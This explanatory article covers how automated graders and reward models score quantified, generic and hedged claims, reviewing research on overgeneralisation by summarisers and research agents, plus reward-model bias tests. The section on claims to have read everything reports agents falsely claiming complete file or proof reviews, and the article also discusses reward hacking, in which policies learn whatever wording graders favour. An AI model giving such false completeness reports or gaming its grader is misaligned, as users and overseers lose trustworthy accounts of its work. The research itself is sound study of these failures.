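# How reward models and automated graders score quantified, generic and hedged claims

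## Quantified, generic and hedged claims, and the graders that score them

Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, cannot have people mark every answer a model writes, so they rely on automated graders. These are computer programs, most of them built on language models, that score answers. The scores influence how the model learns to answer during training and determine how good it appears to be in testing.

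Words such as "all", "some" and "might" set the strength of a claim and affect how graders score it. Answers to the same question could include "all patients benefit from this drug" or "some patients might benefit from this drug". A grader that regularly scores one style above the other will push a model towards that style, whatever the evidence supports. The two styles differ in both scope and certainty. *Scope* is how many cases a claim covers, and under what conditions. *Certainty* is how sure the speaker sounds. A speaker can be sure of a narrow claim ("I'm certain that some patients benefit") or unsure of a wide one ("perhaps all patients benefit"), so a finding about how graders treat certainty is not evidence about how they treat scope.

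### One finding in seven wordings

A writer could report the outcome of a drug trial in any of these ways:

| Wording | Scope | Certainty |
|---|---|---|
| All patients benefit | Every patient | Full |
| Most patients benefit | More than half of patients | Full |
| Patients benefit | Patients in general, no share given | Full |
| Patients typically benefit | The usual case, with room for exceptions | Full |
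| Patients might benefit | Patients in general, no share given | Low |
| The study suggests patients benefit | Patients in general, no share given | Reduced, and tied to one study |
| Patients in the trial benefited | Only the people studied, no share given | Full |

"All", "most" and "typically" are *quantifiers*, which set a claim's scope. "Patients benefit" has no quantifier, so it is a *generic*. *Generics in science communication* (Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues, 2026) gives "statins reduce cardiovascular events" as a medical example, and points out that a generic claim that people benefit from a diet can refer to some, many or all people. "Might" and "the study suggests" are *hedges*, which lower certainty. A *strengthener* such as "I'm certain" raises it, and a claim with neither is a *plain statement*. Five of the seven wordings are plain statements, although their scope ranges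 from every patient to only the people who took part.

In practice, a hedge can convey how widely a claim applies as well as how certain it is. A doctor who has no doubt that a drug works for four people in five may tell a patient "you might benefit"; the "might" then conveys the share of patients who benefit, not doubt about the drug. Readers also take hedged claims to apply less widely. *Generics in science communication* reports an experiment in which 432 people and two language models rated conclusions from psychology and medicine on a five-point scale, from applying "only to the people studied" to applying to "all people". Past-tense versions scored 0.36 points lower than bare generics, and hedged versions scored 0.30 points lower, even though each hedged sentence kept its general subject.

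Researchers who label text by hand have the same difficulty. *An Annotation Scheme for Factuality and its Application to Parliamentary Proceedings* (Goldin, Wigderson and colleagues, 2025) labels almost 5,000 Hebrew sentences from the Israeli parliament, with separate layers for the speaker's confidence, hedges and quantities. But its list of hedges includes "many", "often" and "sometimes", which describe scope. A grader trained on such labels could not tell whether a speaker doubts a claim or is restricting its scope.

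### A trial in which 80 of 100 patients benefit

Suppose that 80 of the 100 patients in the trial benefit. Quantified claims about those 100 people are easy to grade. "All patients benefit" is false, because even one exception would make it false. "Most patients benefit" is true on the standard definition of "most" as more than half. "Some patients benefit" is also true, but it would be true even if only one patient had benefited.

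We can measure how informative each wording is by counting the results it rules out. The number of patients who benefit could be anything from 0 to 100, so there are 101 possible results. "All" rules out 100 of them, "most" rules out 51, and "some" rules out only the result in which nobody benefits. "Patients might benefit", if said before the result is known, rules out almost none. "Eighty of the 100 patients benefited" is true and rules out as many results as "all" does.

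Listeners often take "some" to mean "some but not all". Leslie, Khemlani and Glucksberg (2011), in *Do all ducks lay eggs?*, found that people accepted statements of the type "some triangles have three sides" only 78% of the time, though each is strictly true. A writer who reports the trial with "some" therefore says nothing false but makes the drug sound weaker. "Typically" raises a different problem because it is vague. *Linguists Who Use Probabilistic Models Love Them* (2020) notes that "some", "every", "no" and "most" have precise truth conditions, unlike other quantifiers. Eighty per cent probably satisfies "typically", but it is hard to say whether 60% would.

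The count does not settle whether the generic "patients benefit" is justified. About 80% of Canadians are right-handed, yet "Canadians are right-handed" sounds wrong, an example that Hermans, Schaeken and colleagues (2026) discuss in *When Do Generics Feel Justifiable?* In their experiment, 175 psychology students saw how many members of two invented alien groups had some feature, then rated a generic about one of the groups from −3 (very unjustifiable) to 3 (very justifiable). When about 75% of the group had the feature, the average rating was 1.40, between "rather justifiable" and "justifiable". At 50% it was −0.16, and at 25% it was −1.31. On these figures, people would rate "patients benefit" as only moderately justifiable.

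The claims so far concern only the 100 people in the trial, but most readers will take "patients benefit" to cover patients elsewhere too, which requires an inference from the sample to a population. If the 100 were a random sample of everyone with the disease, a 95% confidence interval for the true share would run from about 71% to 87%, and "most patients benefit" would still be justified. But trials seldom recruit at random. They recruit from particular hospitals and countries, and often exclude people who have other illnesses. *Hasty generalizations and generics in medical research*, a systematic review, found that 52.5% of the articles it examined extended their results beyond the national population sampled, to all patients with a condition or to people in general.

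*Overgeneralisation* means making a claim broader than its evidence supports. A writer can overgeneralise by going from 80 patients to "all", or from the trial's patients to patients everywhere. A writer who says "most patients benefit" avoids the first error but may still make the second.

### Why generics are hard to mark true or false

No single percentage separates the generic claims people accept from those they reject. People accept "ducks lay eggs" although male and immature ducks don't. They also accept "mosquitoes carry the West Nile virus" even though more than 99% of mosquitoes don't, but they reject "Canadians are right-handed", though most Canadians are.

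Leslie and colleagues hypothesise that generics express the mind's default way of generalising, and that people must make an effort to override this default when they interpret a quantifier such as "all". If so, people should sometimes fail to override it and judge "all ducks lay eggs" as if it were "ducks lay eggs". In their first experiment, 56 people answered yes or no to 72 statements, each in a "some", a generic or an "all" form. For traits that belong to one sex, such as laying eggs or having a mane, participants accepted the generic 85% of the time and the false "all" version 51% of the time. Leslie and colleagues call this tendency to accept false "all" statements the generic overgeneralisation effect.

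Participants might instead have accepted "all ducks lay eggs" because they took it to mean all *kinds* of duck, or only female ducks, or because they didn't know that males don't lay eggs. To test the alternative readings, the researchers first told a new group how many ducks there were in the world (431 million, in their example), so that participants would think of individual ducks when they read "all". Acceptance fell to 30%. In another experiment, participants judged statements such as "male ducks lay eggs" before the "all" versions. On 19% of trials, they rejected the statement about males and then accepted the "all" version. The alternative readings and lack of knowledge may therefore explain part of the effect, but not all of it.

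The tendency to accept the "all" version of a generic probably does not extend to medicine, because it depended on the trait. For common features that are not part of what makes a thing the kind of thing it is, such as radios in cars, people accepted the generic 82% of the time and the "all" version only 13% of the time. Benefiting from a drug seems much more like having a radio than like laying eggs. Readers of "patients benefit" may still infer that a very high share of patients do. Peters and colleagues cite earlier work in which undergraduates took generics to cover almost all members of a kind.

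Neufeld, Bosse and colleagues, in *Giving Generic Language Another Thought*, describe this as an asymmetry, because people accept a generic when a modest share of cases fit it but infer a much larger share when they hear one. They also caution that recent studies have complicated the evidence for several of the special effects that researchers attribute to generics. In one experiment they review, people who heard that "most" members of an invented group sleep in tall trees expected the same of a new member, much as people who heard the generic did. Replacing a generic with "most" may therefore have less effect on what readers infer than on what the writer can defend.

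A different approach keeps the idea of a threshold but lets it move. Tessler and Goodman (2016), in *The Language of Generalization*, write *p* for prevalence, the probability that a member of a category has the feature. The literal meanings are then:

some: p > 0

most: p > 0.5

generic: p > θ, where the listener does not know θ

The listener treats every value of θ between 0 and 1 as equally likely, and brings along a prior, P(p), which reflects how common the feature is in comparable categories. On hearing the generic, the listener keeps only the combinations in which p exceeds θ. The chance that a random θ falls below p is simply p, so averaging over the thresholds gives

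L(p | generic) = P(p) × p / m

where *m* is the mean of the prior, that is, the average prevalence in the comparable categories. The generic shifts the listener's belief towards higher prevalence without fixing a number. A speaker who knows the true p then chooses between uttering the generic and staying silent, according to which would leave the listener closer to the truth. Silence leaves the prior as it was, so the choice depends only on the ratio of p to m:

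probability of endorsing the generic = (p/m)^λ / (1 + (p/m)^λ)

The parameter λ sets how strictly the speaker follows the better option. About half of all robins lay eggs and about half are female, but "robins lay eggs" sounds true and "robins are female" does not. In many kinds of animal no member lays eggs, so m is below one half and the ratio is above 1. In nearly every kind half the members are female, so the ratio is 1, the probability is 0.5, and the listener would learn nothing from the sentence.

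Tessler and Goodman tested the account on 30 generics about animals. They asked 100 people to judge the sentences, and asked others to estimate how common each feature was across many species. The model explained 99.8% of the variance in how often people endorsed the sentences. A version with one fixed threshold explained 93%, though it could produce only three grades of answer (true, false and neither), and prevalence alone explained 51%.

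We can apply the same formula to the trial, where p is 0.8. Tessler and Goodman's fitted value of λ, about 2.5, comes from sentences about animals, so the results for the trial are only illustrative.

| Average share of patients who benefit from comparable drugs (m) | Probability of endorsing "patients benefit" |
|---|---|
| 20% | 0.97 |
| 50% | 0.76 |
| 80% | 0.50 |
| 90% | 0.43 |

"Patients benefit" would be a natural way to describe a trial result for a disease that resists most treatments, but it would be slightly misleading for the same result if other drugs work better.

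Hermans and colleagues found much less of this dependence on comparison. Prevalence in the group itself explained 66% of the variance in participants' ratings. Whether the feature was more or less common in the other alien group moved the average rating only from −0.15 to 0.11. But the study limited the gap between the groups to about 20 percentage points, and participants could see the numbers and knew nothing else about the aliens. Ordinary readers of a medical claim have background beliefs and no table, so the comparison probably matters more to them. A grader can mark claims with "all", "most" and "some" using only the figure of 80 in 100, but marking "patients benefit" requires a threshold that nobody has written down.

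### The four kinds of grader

Gehrmann (2025) argues in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* that the systems that score text for training and those that score it for testing do essentially the same job, since both take in generated text and return a measure of its quality. Yet the two research communities are largely separate, and fewer than 10% of the papers they cite are from the other field. Four kinds of grader are in common use.

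A *reward model* is a neural network that takes in a prompt and a response and returns a single number. Developers train it on *preference pairs*, each made up of two responses to one prompt, with one marked as chosen and the other as rejected. They then use it to train a further language model, the *policy*: the policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring responses become more likely. The scores have no natural unit. The Bradley–Terry formula, which dates from 1952, turns the difference between two of them into a probability of preference:

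P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two responses to the same prompt. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5. A lead of one point gives 0.73, two points 0.88 and three points 0.95. Adding ten points to every score leaves these probabilities unchanged, because the formula uses only the difference between scores. Training adjusts the network's weights to raise the probability of the chosen response in each pair, usually by minimising the negative logarithm of that probability. The calculation includes no measure of whether a response is true. If the people who compared responses tended to choose "patients benefit" over "most patients in the trial benefited", the reward model will learn to score the generic higher. The policy may then produce generics because they score higher. Gehrmann describes the general problem, known as reward hacking,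 as optimising for accidental correlations in the reward model instead of learning the intended behaviour.

An *LLM judge* is a general-purpose language model given written instructions for assessing responses. It receives a question and one or two responses, sometimes with a reference answer, and returns a score or picks the better response, often with reasons. Researchers use judges to compare models on benchmarks, and developers use them to produce preference pairs without human raters. A judge is easy to set up because it needs no training data of its own, but it is not necessarily accurate. When Gehrmann asked several models whether a summary's content could be attributed to its source article, a smaller model trained for that task outperformed them. Two of the judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, agreed in 89% of cases, compared with the 73% reported for human raters. Gehrmann thinks this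 suggests that both are influenced by similar features of the text, so their agreement is weak evidence that either is right.

A *claim checker* is a pipeline that splits a response into separate claims, looks for evidence on each one in a set of documents or through a search engine, and decides whether the evidence supports it. Most systems then combine the verdicts into an overall figure, such as the share of claims supported. Researchers use claim checkers mainly to test the factual accuracy of long answers, and developers sometimes use the result as a reward. Both the splitting and the checking can affect scope. For example, splitting may drop a claim's quantifier.

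A *rubric* is a list of weighted criteria. A judge checks a response against each criterion and adds up the weights of those it meets. The score is usually that sum as a fraction of the maximum. Rubrics suit questions with no single right answer, such as requests for medical advice, and developers have begun to use them in training in place of a general preference. Whoever writes the rubric decides how much scope matters. If "states that the drug benefits patients" carries five points and "reports that 20 of the 100 did not benefit" carries two, an answer that makes only the generic claim gets five of the seven points.

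### Two ways for a grader to fail

A grader can reward a claim that is too broad. For the trial, this happens if it scores "all patients benefit" above "most patients benefit", or if it scores an unrestricted "patients benefit" above a claim limited to the people studied when the evidence covers no one else. A policy trained against such a grader learns to overgeneralise.

A grader can also reward a claim so weak that it conveys almost no information. A trial in which 80 of 100 patients improved supports "some patients might benefit", but so does one in which only three improved. A claim checker that scores only the share of supported claims gives full marks to both "some patients benefited" and "80 of the 100 patients benefited", although a patient deciding whether to take the drug needs the second.

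People notice both when a claim is too broad and when it is too weak. In *Generics in science communication*, Peters and colleagues asked which wording best reports a statistically significant, medium-sized effect, and 64% of the human respondents chose "this study suggests", while only 6% chose the bare generic. One respondent called the generic "overconfident" but also complained that the "might" version "avoids stating anything at all". If a grader penalized only broad claims, a policy could satisfy it by writing "some" and "might" wherever possible, which would not address the second complaint.

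## Measuring overgeneralisation in model outputs

A claim is too broad only relative to something else, so anyone measuring overgeneralisation must first choose what to compare the claim with. For a summary of one paper, the natural choice is the paper's own conclusion. This comparison is fairly easy, but it cannot detect an overgeneralisation already in that conclusion. A report that draws on many documents often has no single conclusion to compare with, so researchers have to judge how far the documents together support the claim.

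### Summaries compared with their sources

*Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten language models with the scientific texts they summarised. The models, which are now old, range from GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 2 to ChatGPT-4.5, DeepSeek and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and were last tested in March 2025.

The researchers coded a text as *generalised* if any of its claims about results had at least one of these features:

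- It was a generic, such as "parental warmth is protective".
- It was in the present tense. A past-tense claim refers to the people studied, while a present-tense claim extends the finding beyond them.
- It recommended an action, as in "doctors should offer the drug".

They coded all other texts as *restricted*. For the trial in which 80 of 100 patients benefited, "80 of the 100 patients benefited" is restricted and "patients benefit" is generalised. "Most patients benefit" is also generalised, despite its quantifier, because it is in the present tense.

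A recommendation differs from its evidence more in kind than in scope, but recommendations had little effect on the results. GPT-4 Turbo's summaries of 200 abstracts turned a non-generic conclusion into a generic in 51 cases and changed past tense to present in 41, but added a recommendation in only five. Many of the generalised claims contained "may" or "suggests", but the researchers still counted them as broad, so the study measures scope separately from certainty. The coding was fairly reliable. A third researcher recoded 100 texts without knowing where each came from, and Peters and Chin-Yee report agreement (kappa) of between 0.79 and 0.95, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

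Of the 100 medical abstracts in the study, 20 contained a generalised conclusion. Six models each summarised every abstract twice, once after a plain request and once after a request not to introduce any inaccuracies. The table shows how many of the 100 summaries for each model and request contained a generalised conclusion.

| Model | Plain request | Request for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |
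| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 46 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 56 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |

Asking for accuracy made five of the six models generalise more. The reason is unclear, but Peters and Chin-Yee speculate that naming an error may make it more likely, much as people who try not to think of something tend to think of it. The request also included no instruction about scope, so a model could have followed it by reporting the numbers correctly while dropping the limits on whom they applied to.

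Models also made the opposite error, removing generalised conclusions, but much less often. After the plain request, ChatGPT-4o introduced a generalised conclusion in 48 of its 100 summaries and removed one in only 3 of them. Claude 2, however, was close to even, introducing 10 and removing 13 across 200 abstracts.

In a separate comparison with human writers, three of the ten models (GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek) summarised 100 full medical articles that experts had already summarised for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for other experts. The odds of containing a generalised conclusion were 4.85 times as high for the models' summaries as for the experts' (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70). Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so this does not mean the models generalised nearly five times as often. If 20% of the experts' summaries had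 been generalised, the models' share would be about 55%, which is less than three times as high. Peters and Chin-Yee note that other human writers, such as university press officers, have stronger reasons to exaggerate and might overgeneralise more than these experts did.

The study did not check whether the conclusions in the original texts were justified. *Hasty generalizations and generics in medical research* found that about half of the articles it examined extended their results beyond the population sampled, so some of the originals were probably too broad already, and a summary that copied them would have counted as faithful. Other authors may have claimed less than their evidence allowed, so a broader summary could be correct. Abstracts are a particularly doubtful baseline, because *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) reports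 that, in some fields, a language model rated a paper's main result as stronger when it read the abstract than when it read the discussion. However, that result concerns strength rather than scope and comes from one model and one publisher. Models may also widen a conclusion because, as *Generics in science communication* suggests, they interpret generics more broadly than authors may intend.

### Claims compared with evidence

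Several tests from 2026 compare a claim directly with a passage of evidence. *Relevant Is Not Warranted* (2026) introduces one called ForceBench, which treats a claim as calibrated if

claim_force(c) ≤ evidence_force(e)

Here a claim's *force* includes how strong a relation it asserts (causation is stronger than association), how certain it is, its scope, whether it is still current, and how precise its numbers are. A claim fails if it exceeds the evidence on any of these dimensions, even if it is more cautious on another. For example, if the evidence is "most patients in the trial may have benefited", the claim "some patients in the trial definitely benefited" fails because it is more certain, even though it is narrower.

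*Verifiable by Construction* (2026) applies separate labels to clinical claims that go beyond the quotation cited for them. If a quotation says that a drug helped patients over 65 and the claim says that it helps patients, the label is "scope inflation". This label applies only when the quotation states the narrower group. If the quotation doesn't say who took the drug and the claim adds "in adults of all ages", the label is "unsupported addition". A count of scope inflation would therefore miss some claims that are too broad. Each claim gets only one label, and scope inflation takes priority over "strength inflation", so a claim that is both too broad and too strong isn't counted as strength inflation.

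Other tests combine strength of wording and breadth of generalisation in one score. *RIGOURATE* (2026) gives scientific claims a graded score for overstatement. In its explanations for individual scores, the fault is sometimes a strong word such as "clarifies" and sometimes a generalisation that the data do not support. Its example of a well-stated claim includes the hedge "observations suggest". A combined score makes it hard to tell whether adding a hedge could improve a claim's rating without narrowing its scope.

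### SmoothScore

Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026), in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, studied agents that search the web and write long reports with citations. They use *smoothing* for a conclusion that draws on several pieces of evidence and has some support, but is stronger or broader than the evidence as a whole allows. They measure smoothing with SmoothScore, which has five steps. One of their worked examples is a report's claim that reinforcement learning, especially the kind in which a program can check the model's answers, "will become a mainstream component of reasoning-model training".

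1. A language model copies out the report's main conclusions, usually four to eight of them. It must keep any hedge or condition that stands beside a conclusion, whereas many claim checkers split a report into much smaller pieces.
2. For each conclusion, the model goes through every document that the report cites. It collects supporting evidence in one pass and evidence that a sceptic would raise in another. The example produced 61 supporting items and 77 sceptical ones.
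3. The model lists the topics, or *aspects*, on which the documents bear on the conclusion, and merges duplicates. In the example, one aspect was how well the method works on tasks with checkable answers, and another was how much it depends on a reliable checker.
4. The model files each piece of evidence under an aspect according to its topic, whichever side it supports. Conflicting results on the same point then appear together.
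5. A stronger model, GPT-5, acts as judge and scores the conclusion from 1 to 5.

The score depends on the smallest change that would make the conclusion faithful to the evidence:

| Score | Change needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | None |
| 2 | Add a caveat |
| 3 | Change the scope, quantifier, certainty or comparison |
| 4 | Narrow the conclusion substantially, or present the evidence as mixed |
| 5 | Replace the conclusion |

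The example scored 2, even though the sceptical items outnumbered the supporting ones. The judge's instructions are to weigh evidence by relevance, not by the number of items, and a method can become mainstream without being the only one in use.

The instructions also set out how a claim's wording affects what can defeat it. One sound counterexample defeats "X always works". Isolated counterexamples do not defeat "X can work" or "X generally works". Defeating "X generally works" requires evidence of how common the failures are. These rules fit the ordinary meanings of the words. But the instructions have no rule for a bare generic such as "X works", so the judge has to decide whether to treat it like "always" or like "generally".

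Singha Roy and colleagues scored seven systems on 125 questions from four benchmarks. They regard a score of 3 or more as material smoothing and 4 or more as severe. These are the results on the largest benchmark, ResearcherBench, which has 65 questions about AI research:

| System | Mean score | Scored 3 or more | Scored 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.93 | 27% | 2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1.95 | 29% | 3% |
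| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.36 | 52% | 4% |
| QUEST | 2.50 | 55% | 12% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.52 | 60% | 6% |
| DR Tulu | 2.57 | 61% | 7% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 3.27 | 93% | 35% |

Across all four benchmarks, the share of materially overstated conclusions ranged from 23% to 93%. Of the seven systems, QUEST and DR Tulu are open research agents and the other five are commercial.

Three kinds of error recurred. In *scope expansion*, an agent takes a result from one experimental setting and drops the setting. One report said that models based on self-attention need far fewer parameters and are less prone to overfitting, but the evidence showed advantages only in particular comparisons. This is overgeneralisation in the strict sense. In *unsupported composition*, an agent joins separate findings into a stronger conclusion. One report said that three techniques for saving computation would together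 keep a very large model fast, although none of the evidence tested them together. *Premature closure* is mainly an error of certainty, in which an agent uses language such as "definitively proves". SmoothScore covers all three errors, so a score of 3 can mean that a claim is too broad, stated too confidently, or both.

### How well SmoothScore agrees with people

To test the judge, two of the paper's authors scored 73 of the claims themselves, using the same instructions and without knowing which system had written each one. The judge gave the same score as the first annotator on 56% of claims and was within one point on 93%. The two annotators agreed with each other only slightly more often, at 58% and 96%.

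Agreement looks weaker at the threshold for material smoothing. The first annotator gave 3 or more to only 62% of the claims that the judge scored 3 or more, and thought the rest needed a caveat at most. A figure such as 60% for Sonnet 5 may therefore overstate how often its conclusions go materially beyond the evidence, although the annotator may also have flagged some claims that the judge passed.

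The ranking of systems is more reliable than the percentages. Singha Roy and colleagues also tried Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judges. Both were much stricter than the annotator, and matched the annotator's exact score on only 27% and 19% of claims, respectively. But all three judges, including GPT-5, ranked the sampled systems in the same order as the annotator did, with Luna best, DR Tulu second and Gemini Deep Research worst. The judges exaggerated the differences, however. The annotator's average scores for Luna and Gemini Deep Research were 0.75 points apart, whereas GPT-5's were 1.33 points apart, because GPT-5 was more lenient than the annotator towards Luna and stricter towards Gemini Deep Research.

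### Giving agents the documents and instructions

Agents may leave out a source's limits because they never read them. On ResearcherBench, Luna opened only 19% of the pages it cited and relied on short search extracts for the rest. Sonnet 5 fetched the full text of only 2%, though its search tool may have supplied some content from the others.

Singha Roy and colleagues tested this explanation by having both models write their reports again. Some versions gave the model the full text of the documents it had originally cited and turned off web search. Some versions added instructions to state the setting of each result, report disagreements between sources, avoid combining findings into a stronger conclusion, and avoid conclusive language that the sources did not justify. The table covers 61 of the questions and gives the share of conclusions that scored 3 or more.

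| Condition | Luna | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 29% | 61% |
| Web search with instructions | 26% | 44% |
| Full documents | 23% | 51% |
| Full documents with instructions | 12% | 25% |

For both models, the combination worked much better than either change alone. An agent can state the limits of a result only if it has seen them, and even then it may omit them unless the prompt asks for them. Peters and Chin-Yee also asked for accuracy, but this made most models worse. This may be because the instructions here name the errors to avoid and theirs did not, but the models and tasks also differed, so we can't tell from these two experiments.

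The true improvement may be smaller than it appears in the table, because the instructions warn against the same errors that the judge looks for and so partly prepare the model for the test. SmoothScore also does not penalise a conclusion for saying too little. In one web-search report, an agent advised that an AI system learning new tasks should protect its old knowledge by "soft" methods rather than by permanently freezing parts of the network. The judge gave this a 4, because the evidence also supported freezing. When given the documents and instructions, the agent concluded that the system should protect useful parts of the network by either freezing or soft methods, and the judge gave this a 1. Singha Roy and colleagues describe the central takeaway as unchanged, but the new conclusion no longer tells the reader which method to use, even if the evidence never justified a choice.

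*CalBrief* (2026), a pilot benchmark of 96 research takeaways with human-checked labels, reports that its pipeline's results were systematically too conservative when it applied an explicit policy for matching claims to evidence. The paper attributes most of this to an enlarged set of labels for the strength of a claim, and a smaller part to the policy itself.

In a second experiment, Singha Roy and colleagues tested whether the evidence SmoothScore collects is useful. Luna and Sonnet 5 revised their reports without web access, and GPT-5 scored the results against rubrics that experts wrote for ResearcherBench. With no new material, the revised reports scored only 0.4 and 1.1 points higher, although they were at least 50% longer. With the SmoothScore evidence, Luna gained 4.4 points and Sonnet 5 gained 12.0, slightly more than with the full documents, which were five to ten times as long.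 The evidence therefore contains material that experts want in a report. The experiment did not test the 1-to-5 scores, or whether the calibration instructions cause agents to leave out useful content.

### Certainty as a stand-in for scope

Abu Ahmad, Rauscher and colleagues (2026) introduced SciFactCheck, a benchmark in which models write 200-word paragraphs on 2,500 scientific concepts, in *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?* They defined an overclaim as a statement that exaggerates the scope, exclusivity or certainty of a scientific claim, but measured only certainty because they had no tool for measuring all three.

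SciFactCheck's main tool is an estimator from *Measuring Sentence-Level and Aspect-Level (Un)certainty in Science Communications* (2021), by Pei and Jurgens. The estimator rates how certain each sentence sounds from 1 to 6, and SciFactCheck averages the ratings over a paragraph. These ratings don't measure scope. If 80 of 100 patients benefited, "All patients benefit" is false, but it should get about the same rating as "80 of the 100 patients benefited" because both are stated without hedging. "Perhaps all patients benefit" should get a lower rating than either, even though it still covers all patients. A model could therefore improve its score by adding hedges while continuing to overgeneralise.

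Across 15,000 paragraphs from six models, the certainty score also had no correlation with either of two measures of factual support or with the share of valid citations. This is weak evidence that confident wording and accuracy are unrelated, because the certainty scores hardly varied, with averages for all the models tested between 4.75 and 4.91. The two measures of factual support were also unreliable. They correlated weakly with each other (r = 0.22) and agreed modestly at best with human annotators.

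Abu Ahmad and colleagues found that models with further training on scientific texts used slightly more certain wording than the general-purpose versions (a median of 4.87 against 4.84), but assigned lower probabilities to the words they produced. The scientific versions may have learned the assertive style of scientific papers without gaining knowledge to match. The researchers acknowledge that neither certainty in wording nor these internal probabilities has been validated as a measure of overclaiming.

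### Claims to have read everything

Agents also make universal claims about their own work, such as "I read all the files". These are much easier to check than claims about patients, because the computer keeps a log of what the agent opened, and one unopened file makes the claim false.

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, used such logs to test 12 models. They gave agents five review tasks, including a security audit of 100 files of code and a check of 240 mathematical proofs, and asked them to say how they had scoped the review. The researchers had planted errors in the files. They counted a file as read if the agent's tools returned even one line unique to that file, which is a generous standard. For reviews that missed at least one file, a language-model judge received the list of unread files and decided whether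 the agent had falsely claimed to have read everything, admitted the gap, or left it unmentioned.

Agents missed at least one file in 774 of 1,140 runs, or 67.9%. In 52.8% of those runs, they explicitly claimed full coverage. They didn't mention the gap in another 27.5% and admitted it in 19.6%. In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 stated that it had read all 240 proofs in full, when it had opened one. Other agents misled the reader with a universal claim that was true. GPT-5.6 Terra correctly reported that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules" of a program, but it had not read 85 of them.

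False claims of completeness can hide serious problems. Agents that made them missed 58.2% of the planted errors, compared with 32.4% for agents that had opened every file. Agents that admitted a gap missed 76.8%, but their users knew the review was incomplete. These differences do not come only from how much the agents read, because the percentages combine tasks of different difficulty. Admissions were more common in the proof review, where the errors were hard to spot.

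Smyth and colleagues then reran six of the models, either requiring or prohibiting subagents, which are further copies of a model that take on part of the work. When agents had to use subagents, they completed more reviews, and false claims of full coverage fell from 34.5% to 16.3% of all runs. But among incomplete reviews, the share in which the agent either made a false claim or hid the gap rose from 80.7% to 93.8%.

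The rates apply to demanding tasks, and everyday use may produce lower ones. The researchers chose large collections of files partly because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour. They developed the tasks mainly by testing Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against it. When the judge assessed each incomplete review eight times, it reached the same verdict every time in 91.1% of cases, though this does not show that the verdicts were right. Most disagreements were about whether an agent had made a false claim or merely stayed silent, both of which count as misleading.

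A grader that sees only the final report cannot distinguish a complete review from a false claim of one, and may score the false claim above an honest admission that the review is incomplete. Smyth and colleagues suggest that this could explain why models make such false claims, but they did not test it. They note that OpenAI blamed false claims by its earlier o3 model on graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. OpenAI then trained models on impossible tasks and rewarded them for admitting failure. The GPT-5.6 models, released after that change, still falsely claimed full coverage in 48.4% of their incomplete reviews.

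## What scalar reward models prefer

A scalar reward model outputs a score without an explanation, so researchers who want to learn whether it rewards hedges or broad claims have to compare its scores for different responses. When they write that a reward model *prefers* a response, they mean only that the response gets a higher score.

Comparing the average scores of hedged and unhedged answers can mislead, because people hedge most when they know least. If the hedged answers score lower, the hedges may be responsible, or the cause may be that those answers contain more errors.

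### Testing for one feature

A better test uses counterfactual pairs, two versions of one response that differ in a single feature. Language models can write such pairs cheaply but tend to change other features too. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) found that GPT-4o, when asked to alter one feature of a film review, nearly always corrected the spelling as well. If the new version scores higher, the corrected spelling may be the reason.

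Their solution is to rewrite twice. To measure the effect of a hedge on a response that already has one:

1. A language model removes the hedge, with instructions to change nothing else.
2. The language model takes this new version and puts a hedge back in.
3. The reward model scores both rewritten versions. The original plays no further part.
4. The researchers subtract the score without the hedge from the score with it, and average the result over many responses.

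If a response starts without a hedge, the language model adds one first and then removes it. The calculation is the same in both cases:

effect = R(rewritten version with the feature) − R(rewritten version without it)

Both versions have passed through the language model, so both have the corrected spelling, and its effect cancels out.

Reber and colleagues checked the method on a feature that should have no effect, namely whether a film review begins with a vowel. They added spelling errors only to the reviews that did. These are the scores for one of them:

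| Version | Begins with a vowel | Spelling errors | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Yes | Yes | −7.6 |
| First rewrite | No | No | −5.6 |
| Second rewrite | Yes | No | −5.6 |

Comparing the original with the first rewrite suggests that an opening vowel lowers the score by 2.0 points, but comparing the two rewrites gives the correct effect, which is zero. Over the whole set of reviews, the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero however many errors the researchers added, while the other estimates moved further from zero. When Reber and colleagues used the double-rewrite method on several leading reward models, they estimated a much smaller effect of length than a simple comparison of long and short responses suggested.

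The method assumes that the language model makes the same unwanted changes whether it is adding or removing the feature, and that the effect of those changes on the score does not depend on the feature. The first assumption is doubtful for hedges and quantifiers. A sentence with "it is possible that" is longer than the same sentence without it, so the two versions still differ in length. If the reward model gives shorter answers higher scores, the method will count that as a penalty for hedging.

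### Skew and "miscalibration"

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, used the double-rewrite method to test reward models for five features, including jargon and vagueness. They summarised the results with two measures:

skew = share of pairs in which the version with more of the feature scores higher

miscalibration = share of pairs in which the reward model and the majority of human raters choose differently

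The second name refers to how often a reward model disagrees with people, so a model that chose at random would score about 50%. The name is confusing because calibration usually means that a speaker's confidence matches how often the speaker is right.

Reward models can strongly favor a feature and still usually agree with people. They chose the more structured response, such as one with a numbered list, in 89.5% of pairs, but disagreed with people in only about 15%, because people liked structure too. With jargon, they disagreed with people in more than half of pairs, although they chose the more technical version in only 47.5%. People chose it in 20.9%, often in different pairs from the reward models.

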